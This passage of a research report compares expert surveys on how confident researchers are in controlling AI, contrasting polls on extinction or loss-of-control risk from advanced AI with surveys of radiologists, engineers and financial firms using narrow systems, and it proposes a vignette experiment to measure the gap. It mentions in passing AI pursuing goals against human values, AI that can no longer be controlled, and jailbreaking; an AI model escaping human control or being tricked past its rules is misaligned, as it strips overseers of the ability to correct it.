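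The difference probably arises because AI Impacts pays its respondents and reminds them many times, whereas the UCL team paid nothing and sent two reminders. People who answer a survey for free are more likely to be interested in its subject, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection of this kind.

The survey's main finding can hold even with considerable nonresponse bias. If people whose top worry is existential risk were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 9.5% instead of 3.4%, which is still a small minority.

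The UCL team argues that when AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability of extinction, it treats them as if their expertise let them see the future and leaves them no room to describe the risk in another way. The team also says that forecasting surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also objected to the framing. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts invited him to take part in 2023, and that he declined after reading the questions. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

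Dietterich's refusal makes the criticism more serious, because a survey whose wording puts off sceptics will miss their low estimates. The complaint about hidden diversity is weaker, because AI Impacts publishes the wide spread of its answers. A list of worries in which each person names one thing arguably hides more, since it doesn't show how likely the other 97% think an existential catastrophe is.

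### How 3% and 51% can both be right

In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 51% of researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. A few months earlier, 3% of the UCL sample had named existential risk as their main worry. The surveys asked different questions, and a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance while worrying more about something else.

A researcher could answer the UCL and AI Impacts surveys very differently without changing her mind, because they asked different questions. For example, she might think that fake videos are almost certain to damage elections, and that there is a 10% chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity. She might well write "misinformation" when asked what worries her most, and she would write "10%" when asked for the probability of disempowerment. If every researcher answered this way, the UCL survey would have found nobody who named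 existential risk, even though everybody in the AI Impacts survey would have put the chance of disempowerment at 10%.

The UCL result is good evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with losing control of AI, but poor evidence that they consider it impossible. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance of the end of humanity and still not name it as a worry, because few people seem to rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. People also worry about what they have already seen happen, what their own work contributes to and what someone could do something about. However, a researcher who gives a probability only when asked in a questionnaire may hold that belief more loosely than one she would bring up herself.

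A more recent poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, put both kinds of question to the same 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Another 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. So at least a fifth of the sample gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance but chose something other than misalignment as the greatest risk. Some of them may have expected misuse to cause the catastrophe.

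The 20.4% is also five times the share of UCL respondents who named alignment or control. Two years of news could explain part of the difference, and the poll took place soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about human extinction. But the form of the question probably matters too. A closed question lets people tick misalignment even if they would never have thought of it themselves, and it offers only a few broad alternatives, whereas people answering an open question can name anything, including hype, privacy and the cost of computers.

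Cybernews also asked about systems that could improve themselves with little human help. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. This is one of the few survey questions about a specific kind of system, but that kind is defined by skill at AI research, which a system could have without being good at much else.

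The poll had 103 respondents, too few for precise conclusions. The 20.4% figure for misalignment represents 21 people and has a margin of error of about eight points, even if the sample was random. Playtech reports that respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, not necessarily peer-reviewed, but gives no response rate. The comparison between the two questions is more reliable than either percentage because the same people answered both.

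### Experts on AI risk

Other surveys sample people who already work on the dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, respondents needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore includes policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers. Only nine members reported working at a frontier AI company.

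The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert assessed only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was "to occur from" that risk by 2030. The quoted wording is from the dashboard published by MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study.

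They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. One of the risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the team calls misalignment. On average, the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with mitigations.

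These figures cover more than extinction. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable damage to society, so a faulty system that crippled a few large banks could qualify. The figures are means, not medians, and cover only five years, whereas AI Impacts' general question has no time limit.

The fall from 17% to 9% suggests that these experts have some confidence in control, though it is limited: they think ordinary, affordable precautions could prevent about half of the catastrophes that misaligned AI would otherwise cause. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the drop, since the risks that started highest had the most room to fall. They also described the mitigations vaguely, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing system.

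The panel also rated "lack of capability or robustness", the risk that AI fails to perform reliably when conditions vary. With mitigations in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, and above 10% for only five. Robustness was not one of those five, so its figure must be between 5% and 10%, close to the 9% for misalignment.

The 5% minimum may be partly a result of the form's design. Even exposure to toxic content was given at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, although one of the experts who rated it thought that unlikely. People asked to share 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box. This would raise the figures for the mildest risks most, and it could make robustness look closer to misalignment than the experts believed.

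The definitions of both risks refer to "AI systems" without specifying a kind, and the experts' written comments suggest that they had different kinds in mind. On misalignment, one imagined frontier models that by 2030 could do 40 to 80 hours of a software engineer's work unaided and use that ability to attack critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a single goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. On robustness, one expert wrote about a bank's fraud-detection system going down, while another listed "jailbreaking", a problem mostly with chatbots in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules.

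The comment about narrow systems comes close to the comparison that the surveys lack. Its author expected narrow systems to cause many smaller misalignments, with real economic and social damage, whereas a single superintelligence could turn out either aligned or catastrophic. This expert evidently did not assume that narrow systems would stay under control, but thought their failures would be less severe.

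The Delphi team asked separately about developers of general-purpose models and developers of specialised systems. For nearly all the risks, the experts judged general-purpose developers "highly" or "primarily" responsible for dealing with the problem. The team's definition of responsibility combines how far someone contributes to a harm, how able they are to prevent it and how far they ought to take the lead. A high rating could therefore mean that general-purpose developers are creating the danger or that they are best placed to stop it, so it doesn't show that the experts think general-purpose AI is harder to control. One expert held specialised developers primarily responsible for dangerous capabilities in their own fields, because biology models could help someone make weapons.

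At the end, every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from all 24. No more than 27% of the panel chose any one risk, and the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by severity. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

The panel's figures are probably too high. About a fifth of the people invited directly completed the survey, and others nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may be more worried than experts in general, and that each rated the topics most likely to alarm them. They also cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did.

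Selection influences the highest estimates even more. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In February 2026, 59 people gave answers and allowed the organisers to publish them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to build a career on it, and even less likely to attend a summit about it. The attendees have thought hard about losing control of AI, and some know a great deal about it, but the 25% describes opinion within a movement and should not be averaged with the results for AI researchers in general.

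### Surveys about AGI, regulation and personal control

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other expert surveys that are sometimes mentioned in the same debate, although they covered different questions. In one, 475 AAAI members gave their views on the direction of the field, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This bears on control only through timing, because someone who believes AGI needs an undiscovered breakthrough can be relaxed about controlling it without knowing how to do so. The belief persisted to some extent in the Cybernews poll, where 52.4% thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, but 22.3% thought it already existed.

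The AAAI respondents also had to choose whether to prioritize designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" or pursuing AGI directly, and 77% chose the former and 23% the latter. This is a rather weak measure of caution, because few people would oppose acceptable risk. It also doesn't show whether the majority thought such a design was achievable for AGI or simply preferred to work on something else.

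Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they contacted, and grouped them by the pattern of their answers about AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Members of the public were about half as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. The scientists' answers fit AI Impacts' finding that researchers are hopeful about advanced AI but still give disaster a real chance, although the risks in Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey were AI's effects on society in general.

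The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts is easy to misquote because it uses the word "control" to mean people's say over how AI is used in their own lives. It didn't measure whether engineers can keep a powerful system from misbehaving. If a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, for example, the program may do exactly what the bank wants, and the bank can switch it off at any time, yet the applicants have no control over it in Pew's sense. That would be true even if the program were as simple and narrow as a scoring formula. Experts who want people to have more of this kind of control are asking for rights and rules, and Pew did find that both experts and the public wanted more regulation, even though the experts were more optimistic about the technology.

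## How confident are researchers and engineers in controlling specialised systems?

Specialists who work with narrow AI systems report frequent errors, and much of their control comes from leaving the final decision to a person. The evidence comes mostly from small surveys of doctors, engineers and financial firms. They build or use such systems but seldom publish AI research, so they are a different group from the one AI Impacts polls.

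### Radiologists and a haemorrhage detector

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists at an American practice that reads scans remotely. All had access to CINA, a commercial program that marks possible bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the program.

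| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| It correctly identifies most haemorrhages | 32.3% |
| It rarely misses clinically important ones | 43.1% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I trust it when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override it | 32.3% |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

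Radiologists could also answer "neutral", so the first row doesn't mean that two-thirds thought the program missed most haemorrhages. The survey covers one product in one practice and measures opinions, not the program's accuracy.

Still, these radiologists had limited confidence that the program would behave as intended. They had nearly complete control over it, because the program only adds marks to an image and the radiologist decides what the scan shows. That control has a drawback if a third of them fear a lawsuit when they exercise it. It also makes the program less useful, since almost no radiologist believes the program's result when it differs from their own reading, so it will seldom catch a bleed they have missed.

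### What confidence rests on

Engineers usually base their confidence in a specialised system on a written specification, a stated operating domain, tests within that domain, monitoring after release and a fallback for when it fails. The haemorrhage detector is a fairly simple example of how these work together.

Its task is to mark suspected bleeding on head scans taken without contrast dye. Experts can look at a scan and decide whether it shows bleeding, so testers can count the program's mistakes. A specification might then say that the program must find at least 95% of haemorrhages and raise a false alarm on at most 5% of other scans. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

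The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to meet its specification. For the detector, this includes the type of scan and should also include the kinds of patient and scanner. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, treats a defined operating domain as one of three foundations of trust, along with robustness and the ability to explain a system's outputs.

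Developers then test the program on scans that they kept out of its training and whose correct diagnoses they know. If these scans represent the operating domain well, the program's error rates in the hospital should be similar.

Specialised AI systems still need monitoring after release. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. They found that monitoring was still new, partly because most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common method was to go back and compare the program's results with radiologists' reports by hand. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms since 2019. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how it monitors them and note that few other reports of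 practical experience exist.

Radiologists read every scan, so the patient still gets a diagnosis if the haemorrhage detector crashes or its result arrives late. But radiologists are a reliable fallback only if they look just as carefully after the program has found nothing. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 6.2% said they tended to scrutinise such scans less. The true figure could be higher, because people may not notice this habit or want to report it.

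### When the data change

A detector can pass its tests and then disappoint its users because the mix of patients is different. Suppose it finds 95% of haemorrhages and raises false alarms on 5% of the other scans. If a fraction *p* of all scans show bleeding, the share of its alerts that are correct is:

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

Developers might test a program that detects bleeding on 1,000 scans, 200 of which show bleeding. It would raise 190 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 83% of its alerts would be right. In a practice where only 20 scans in 1,000 show bleeding, it would raise 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only 28% would be right. The program would still meet its specification, but its users would reasonably see it as a nuisance. Del Gaizo and colleagues mention an earlier deployment where this "accuracy paradox" occurred, and the paradox may explain some of the complaints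 in their own survey.

Changes in the images are a more serious problem because they can change the error rates. Radiologists in the survey blamed false alarms on calcium deposits, patients who moved and streaks in the image. If a hospital bought a scanner that produced more streaks, the 5% false-alarm rate from the original tests might no longer apply, and someone would have to measure the new rate. Engineers call this "data drift", a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives.

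Monitoring can detect drift in two main ways, and both have gaps. Software can compare the statistical properties of new scans with those of the training scans. This needs no diagnoses, but it can't show whether a change in the scans is causing the program to make more mistakes. Staff can also compare the program's results with the radiologists' reports, which reveals many mistakes. However, if the program and the radiologist both miss the same small bleed, their results will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error. Such errors are the most likely to harm a patient because the radiologist hasn't caught them either.

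Radiologists seem well aware that test results may not transfer to new settings. *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore in 2023 and early 2024, each of whom had read at least 500 mammograms with AI assistance. Their average confidence in using AI as a companion reader was 5.4 out of 10. When asked about different kinds of evidence, they gave 9.3 for software tested on local data and 5.8 for software that only its vendor had analysed. The sample was tiny, all from one department, and more than half were junior residents, but the large gap suggests that their confidence depended more on where the software had been tested than on how narrow its task was.

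Radiologists interviewed in Singapore also said the software could not account for changes that a human reader would consider. One said it could not tell the effects of earlier surgery or radiotherapy from cancer. Another said it could not compare a new mammogram with the patient's previous ones.

### Engineers and financial firms

Engineers in other industries report similar trouble. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. Seventy per cent had encountered problems in systems already in use. The most common problem was poor or declining output quality (38% of the problems reported), followed by slow responses (25%).

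Most respondents (77%) monitored their systems. About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with roughly half of those who did not. This may be because teams start monitoring after something goes wrong, or because teams that don't monitor miss problems.

Respondents were often slow to find and fix problems. Only 16% said they usually did so in less than a day, while 44% needed one or two days and about 40% needed three or more. A shop could probably tolerate a week of bad product recommendations, but a hospital would scan many patients with a faulty detector in that time.

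These results cover more than narrow systems. Respondents had used generative AI, which produces text or images, more than any other technique, slightly ahead of conventional training on labelled examples. They often monitored generative systems by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools, but people with specialised applications reported a similar shortage. The sample was also rather inexperienced, since just over half had worked with machine learning for three years or less.

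For an earlier study of deliberate attacks, such as feeding a system corrupted training data, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. In the resulting paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper also gives this figure as 25 out of 28, but its detailed results support the lower number. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure, which suggests that some confidence in these systems was misplaced.

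A later study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), also found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because the practitioners' organisations put functionality first. Kumar and colleagues left out accidental failures, including data drift, so their results cover only part of the control problem. Deliberate attacks and accidental failures overlap in fraud detection, where criminals have a reason to change their behaviour until the system no longer recognises it.

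The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, a third of which used AI to detect fraud. Foundation models, the large models behind most general-purpose AI, accounted for only 17% of uses, so most of the answers probably concern narrower systems. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 34% said they had a "complete understanding" of the technologies they used and 46% only a "partial understanding", largely because they had bought models from other companies. Of the firms that used AI, 88% tracked accuracy or similar measures and 72% robustness and stability. They allowed fully autonomous decisions in only 2% of uses.

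The latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, no longer provides much evidence about specialised systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI now makes up 56% of the systems firms report. Most firms use agents to advise staff, and 2% of respondents have deployed agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and questions changed between rounds, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

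### Cars, aircraft and trains

A vehicle's fallback has to work within seconds. The standard scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) explains that a driver at Level 2 must watch the road at all times, and one at Level 3 must be ready to take over. Higher levels remove this human fallback, and a Level 5 car would drive itself in any environment, though driving would still be its only task.

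AI researchers have taken the safety of self-driving cars seriously for years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in late 2019, about 17% of those contacted. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years. Safe autonomous vehicles and the prevention of critical AI system failures were both among the top five. The ratings measure importance rather than confidence, but they suggest that respondents didn't regard the safety of narrow systems as settled.

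In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The survey's definition of AI safety covered robustness, trustworthiness and behaviour that matches the operator's intentions, which apply to a car or a medical classifier as much as to a chatbot.

Aviation regulators require especially detailed evidence, and machine learning fits their procedures badly. Engineers develop conventional aviation software from documented requirements and check each stage against them. A neural network learns from examples, so no line of code contains its rule for recognising a runway sign. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this mismatch as a recurring challenge. It cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient for every level of risk. Mathematical proofs, monitoring during operation and limits built into the surrounding system each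 meet only some of the requirements.

Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the usual process only up to level C, and only for selected applications, such as a classifier for runway signs. Giving a system a narrow task is therefore not enough to satisfy the standards when a mistake could bring down an aircraft. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says that railways still lack the necessary certification standards and describes aerospace and car manufacturing as more advanced, although aviation researchers are not satisfied with their own progress either.

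Safety engineers often present their evidence in an "assurance case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports, from its review of earlier research, that people in the field consider it important but difficult to judge how much confidence such a case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably express this confidence as a probability. Engineers who approve a specialised system may therefore be satisfied with the evidence but unable to express their confidence as a figure such as 99%.

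### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. It excludes remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. At one count, 2,981 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter.

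Such a quadcopter is a specialised system, but the letter isn't good evidence that researchers thought it would malfunction. The letter's main argument is that countries should not start an arms race in military AI. The ban would cover even a quadcopter that killed exactly the people its operators had described, because no person would have chosen each target. The signatories were defending human authority over the decision to kill, which reliable engineering alone does not provide. The signatures also don't show what share of researchers agreed, because the letter did not record how many disagreed.

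In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance for intelligence agencies, and 6% on military logistics. All three applications can be narrow, so the purpose of the system evidently mattered a great deal. Distrust of the people in charge may also have mattered, since respondents who did research in the United States gave its military an average trust score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3.

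Other specialists believed that people could control such weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they would not act out of fear or anger. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against those laws and block any that broke them. The US Department of Defense similarly permitted autonomy in weapons in a 2012 directive, subject to rigorous testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment". Elektor Magazine's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel among the countries that opposed a ban in 2015.

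The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as control. Arkin thought a commander could exercise control in advance by setting rules that the weapon reliably obeyed, whereas supporters of the ban wanted a person involved in selecting targets. They could also disagree about whether the rules would work. A programmer can specify a type of tank fairly precisely, but specifying when a wounded soldier has stopped fighting is much harder. The enemy also has good reason to disguise targets and create conditions that the testers did not foresee, so data drift in war may be deliberate.

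Armies are already using autonomous systems, before any agreement has been reached. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia.

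## Can the answers about the two kinds of system be compared?

No known survey asks the same researchers the same question about controlling a narrow system and a general-purpose one. Eight searches in October 2026, six of arXiv and two of the wider web, found none. They did not cover news archives or the medical research database PubMed, so such a survey may still exist.

### The nearest surveys

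Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, came closest to allowing this comparison. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, some describing narrow uses and others very broad abilities. Each of 119 academics who work on AI then rated a random 15 statements on, among other things, how likely the development was and how risky it would be for them personally. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 (will not happen, low risk) to +100 (will happen, high risk).

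The table shows the academics' average ratings for some of the statements. Brauner and colleagues did not sort the statements into narrow and broad, so the narrow/broad column is only a rough grouping.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Kind | Likelihood | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies, takes off and lands aeroplanes by itself | Narrow | +45 | −13 |
| drives cars independently | Narrow | +60 | −11 |
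| carries out medical diagnoses | Narrow | +79 | +5 |
| decides who gets an important loan | Narrow | +68 | +29 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | Narrow | +55 | +56 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | Broad | +25 | +10 |
| is more intelligent than humans | Broad | −6 | +16 |
| can recreate itself | Unclear | +12 | +60 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | Unclear | −24 | +44 |

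The academics saw more personal risk in software that makes hiring decisions than in AI that is more intelligent than humans, so perceived risk did not rise with how general the system was. But a hiring program could be risky even when it is under control, because it does exactly what a prejudiced employer wants.

The only statement about losing control isn't specific to either kind of system. On average, the academics thought it unlikely to come true within ten years, while 1,100 members of the German public thought it somewhat likely (+18). The academics also thought it unlikely that AI would always be subordinate to people at work (−15), so their confidence had limits.

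Only about 25 academics rated each statement, so each average has a margin of error of roughly 25 points, judging by the overall spread of answers. The team recruited the academics partly through its own contacts, and 77 of the 119 were from Germany.

Other surveys cover only part of the comparison. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that asked the same 2,000 American adults about two levels of advanced AI. 57% thought that developers should never build expert-level AI or should stop until it is proven safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same about superhuman AI. The respondents were not researchers, and neither system was narrow. The poll also didn't measure confidence in control directly, since someone who wants proof of control before development may be confident that the proof will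 come.

In 2023, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future explained the difference between narrow AI and AGI to 328 experts, but then asked them whether AGI would be in wide use by 2040. The Pew Research Center had earlier canvassed technologists about narrow AI, such as Apple's Siri, asking whether AI would improve people's lives (VentureBeat, 2018).

### Why subtracting one survey from another fails

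Without a direct comparison, subtracting the result of a survey about narrow systems from the result of one about advanced AI can give absurd answers. About 32% of the radiologists surveyed about a haemorrhage detector agreed that it found most haemorrhages. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control future AI would lead to extinction or something similar, and so a 90% chance that it would not. Subtracting 32 from 90 would suggest 58 points more confidence in future advanced AI than in the haemorrhage detector.

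One of those figures is a share of people and the other is a probability, so the subtraction is meaningless from the start. Even if both surveys had used the same scale, their questions would differ in at least six ways:

| | Haemorrhage detector survey | AI Impacts' control question |
|---|---|---|
| System | One commercial program | "Future advanced AI systems" |
| Capability | That of a product in use | Unstated, presumably human level or beyond |
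| Date | Now | Any time in the future |
| Severity of failure | A missed bleed | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Sense of control | The program does its task correctly | People can keep AI from disempowering them |
| Respondents | 65 radiologists | 600 to 700 AI researchers |

The gap between two such results could come from any of these differences, and nothing in the data would show which.

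Answers about general-purpose AI can differ greatly depending on the capability and date of the systems in question. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described broad agreement among experts that existing general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because they were not capable enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But in December 2024, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome from future AI. Comparing current narrow systems with future general-purpose ones therefore mixes the effects of breadth and time.

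The choice of respondents can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three groups' responses to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and 93% of the audience at the Harvard event in 2026, surveyed before the talk began. The wording cannot explain this 53-point range, although the different dates might explain some of it.

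Differences in severity are easy to overlook because they are often built into the examples. Here is an invented case. Suppose a polling firm asks 500 AI researchers two questions:

- "Are you seriously worried that operators will fail to stop a faulty AI program, which can only balance a power grid, before it dims the lights in one street?" Ten per cent say yes.
- "Are you seriously worried that operators will fail to stop a faulty general-purpose AI system, which is balancing a power grid, before it blacks out the whole country?" Sixty per cent say yes.

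Suppose the firm repeats the first question with a national blackout in place of the dimmed lights, and 60% say yes again. These imaginary researchers are equally worried about a blackout whichever kind of system causes it, so the firm would be wrong to announce that they are six times as worried about controlling general-purpose AI.

One remedy is to ask about likelihood and severity separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used separate scales for the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. A general severity scale can still cause problems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the definitions of their five levels could have moved some risks across the 10% line. They also point out that the examples within a level may not be equally bad. Their top level included both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, which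 might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. A survey about control should instead name one specific harm and use it throughout.

### A survey that would measure the gap

A vignette experiment is probably the best way to isolate the effect of a system's breadth. Vignettes are short descriptions of a person, thing or situation, and experimenters systematically vary their details. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, used the method to study what people in Austria considered a fair income gap between men and women. The method suits questions about AI because AI researchers can respond to a description of a system that nobody has built yet.

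The survey team would assign the descriptions at random, as AI Impacts does with versions of its questions, so any difference in the answers beyond chance would come from the descriptions.

Breadth, capability and autonomy would each have two settings, making eight descriptions, all of them plausible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system independently of its capability. A description can convey the level of autonomy in a few words, as in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), where respondents compared hiring systems in which "AI decides alone" with others in which "AI suggests, human decides".

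Here are two of the eight descriptions, which differ only in breadth:

> **Narrow.** A hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses. This is the only task the system can do. It sets doses as well as the best specialist doctors. It changes doses without waiting for staff to approve them. It can read patients' records and adjust their insulin pumps, but it cannot reach any other equipment.

> **General-purpose.** A hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses. The system can also do most other work that people do at a computer, about as well as an average employee. It sets doses as well as the best specialist doctors. It changes doses without waiting for staff to approve them. It can read patients' records and adjust their insulin pumps, but it cannot reach any other equipment.

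At the lower level of capability, the system would set doses about as well as a newly qualified doctor. At the lower level of autonomy, it would suggest doses for a nurse to approve. Every respondent would then say whether they agreed with the same statement: "If this system began to set dangerous doses, the hospital's staff would be able to correct or stop it before a patient died." This statement concerns operator control and fixes the severity of failure at one death. Respondents could also say whether they agreed with a second statement, that the system would do what the hospital intended.

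Random assignment does not ensure that a difference in answers is due to breadth alone. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) showed that when people learn one fact about a scenario, they revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, respondents who read that a country is a democracy become more likely to assume that it is in Europe. A researcher who reads "general-purpose" might similarly assume that the system is more capable, has wider access or comes from a company she distrusts, and those assumptions would also affect her answer.

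In experiments by Dafoe and colleagues, asking respondents to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details did help, but only for those details and closely related ones. Both descriptions therefore specify performance, autonomy and access. To detect any remaining assumptions, the survey team could add a placebo question about something that breadth should not affect, such as how well the hospital trains its staff. If the two groups answered it differently, the descriptions would have led them to assume differences other than breadth.

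The team should also check that respondents noticed the details that were supposed to differ. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes such a check. In that experiment, 274 people in the United States read about Corion, a fictional assistant whose autonomy depended on the version they saw. They then rated how far Corion could control itself and decide its own goals.

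Fixing so many details may remove the reason researchers distrust general-purpose AI. People often give broad systems broad access because they can do many things, and no hospital would buy one only to set insulin doses. So two more groups should read only that a hospital uses "a narrow AI system" or "a general-purpose AI system" to help treat patients. Their answers would show how researchers react to everything they associate with each label, which is closer to what most people mean by the common claim. Answers to the detailed descriptions would show how much of the reaction is due to breadth alone.

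A label may also have no effect on people's answers. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from a survey by AI governance researchers, reports an experiment that randomly used "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" in a statement about the need for careful management. The choice of term did not change how people responded.

Each researcher should first read a description of one kind of system, so that the main comparison is between people who don't know what the survey is testing. They could then read a description of the other kind, which would give answers about both from the same people. Treischl and Wolbring note in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments* that it is still unresolved how well answers about hypothetical cases predict behaviour. For example, a researcher might agree that staff could stop the system but still not want it connected to her own insulin pump.

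### How many researchers it would take

Suppose 80% of researchers would agree with the statement about the narrow system and 70% would agree with it about the general-purpose one. The survey needs enough respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard approximation for the number in each group is:

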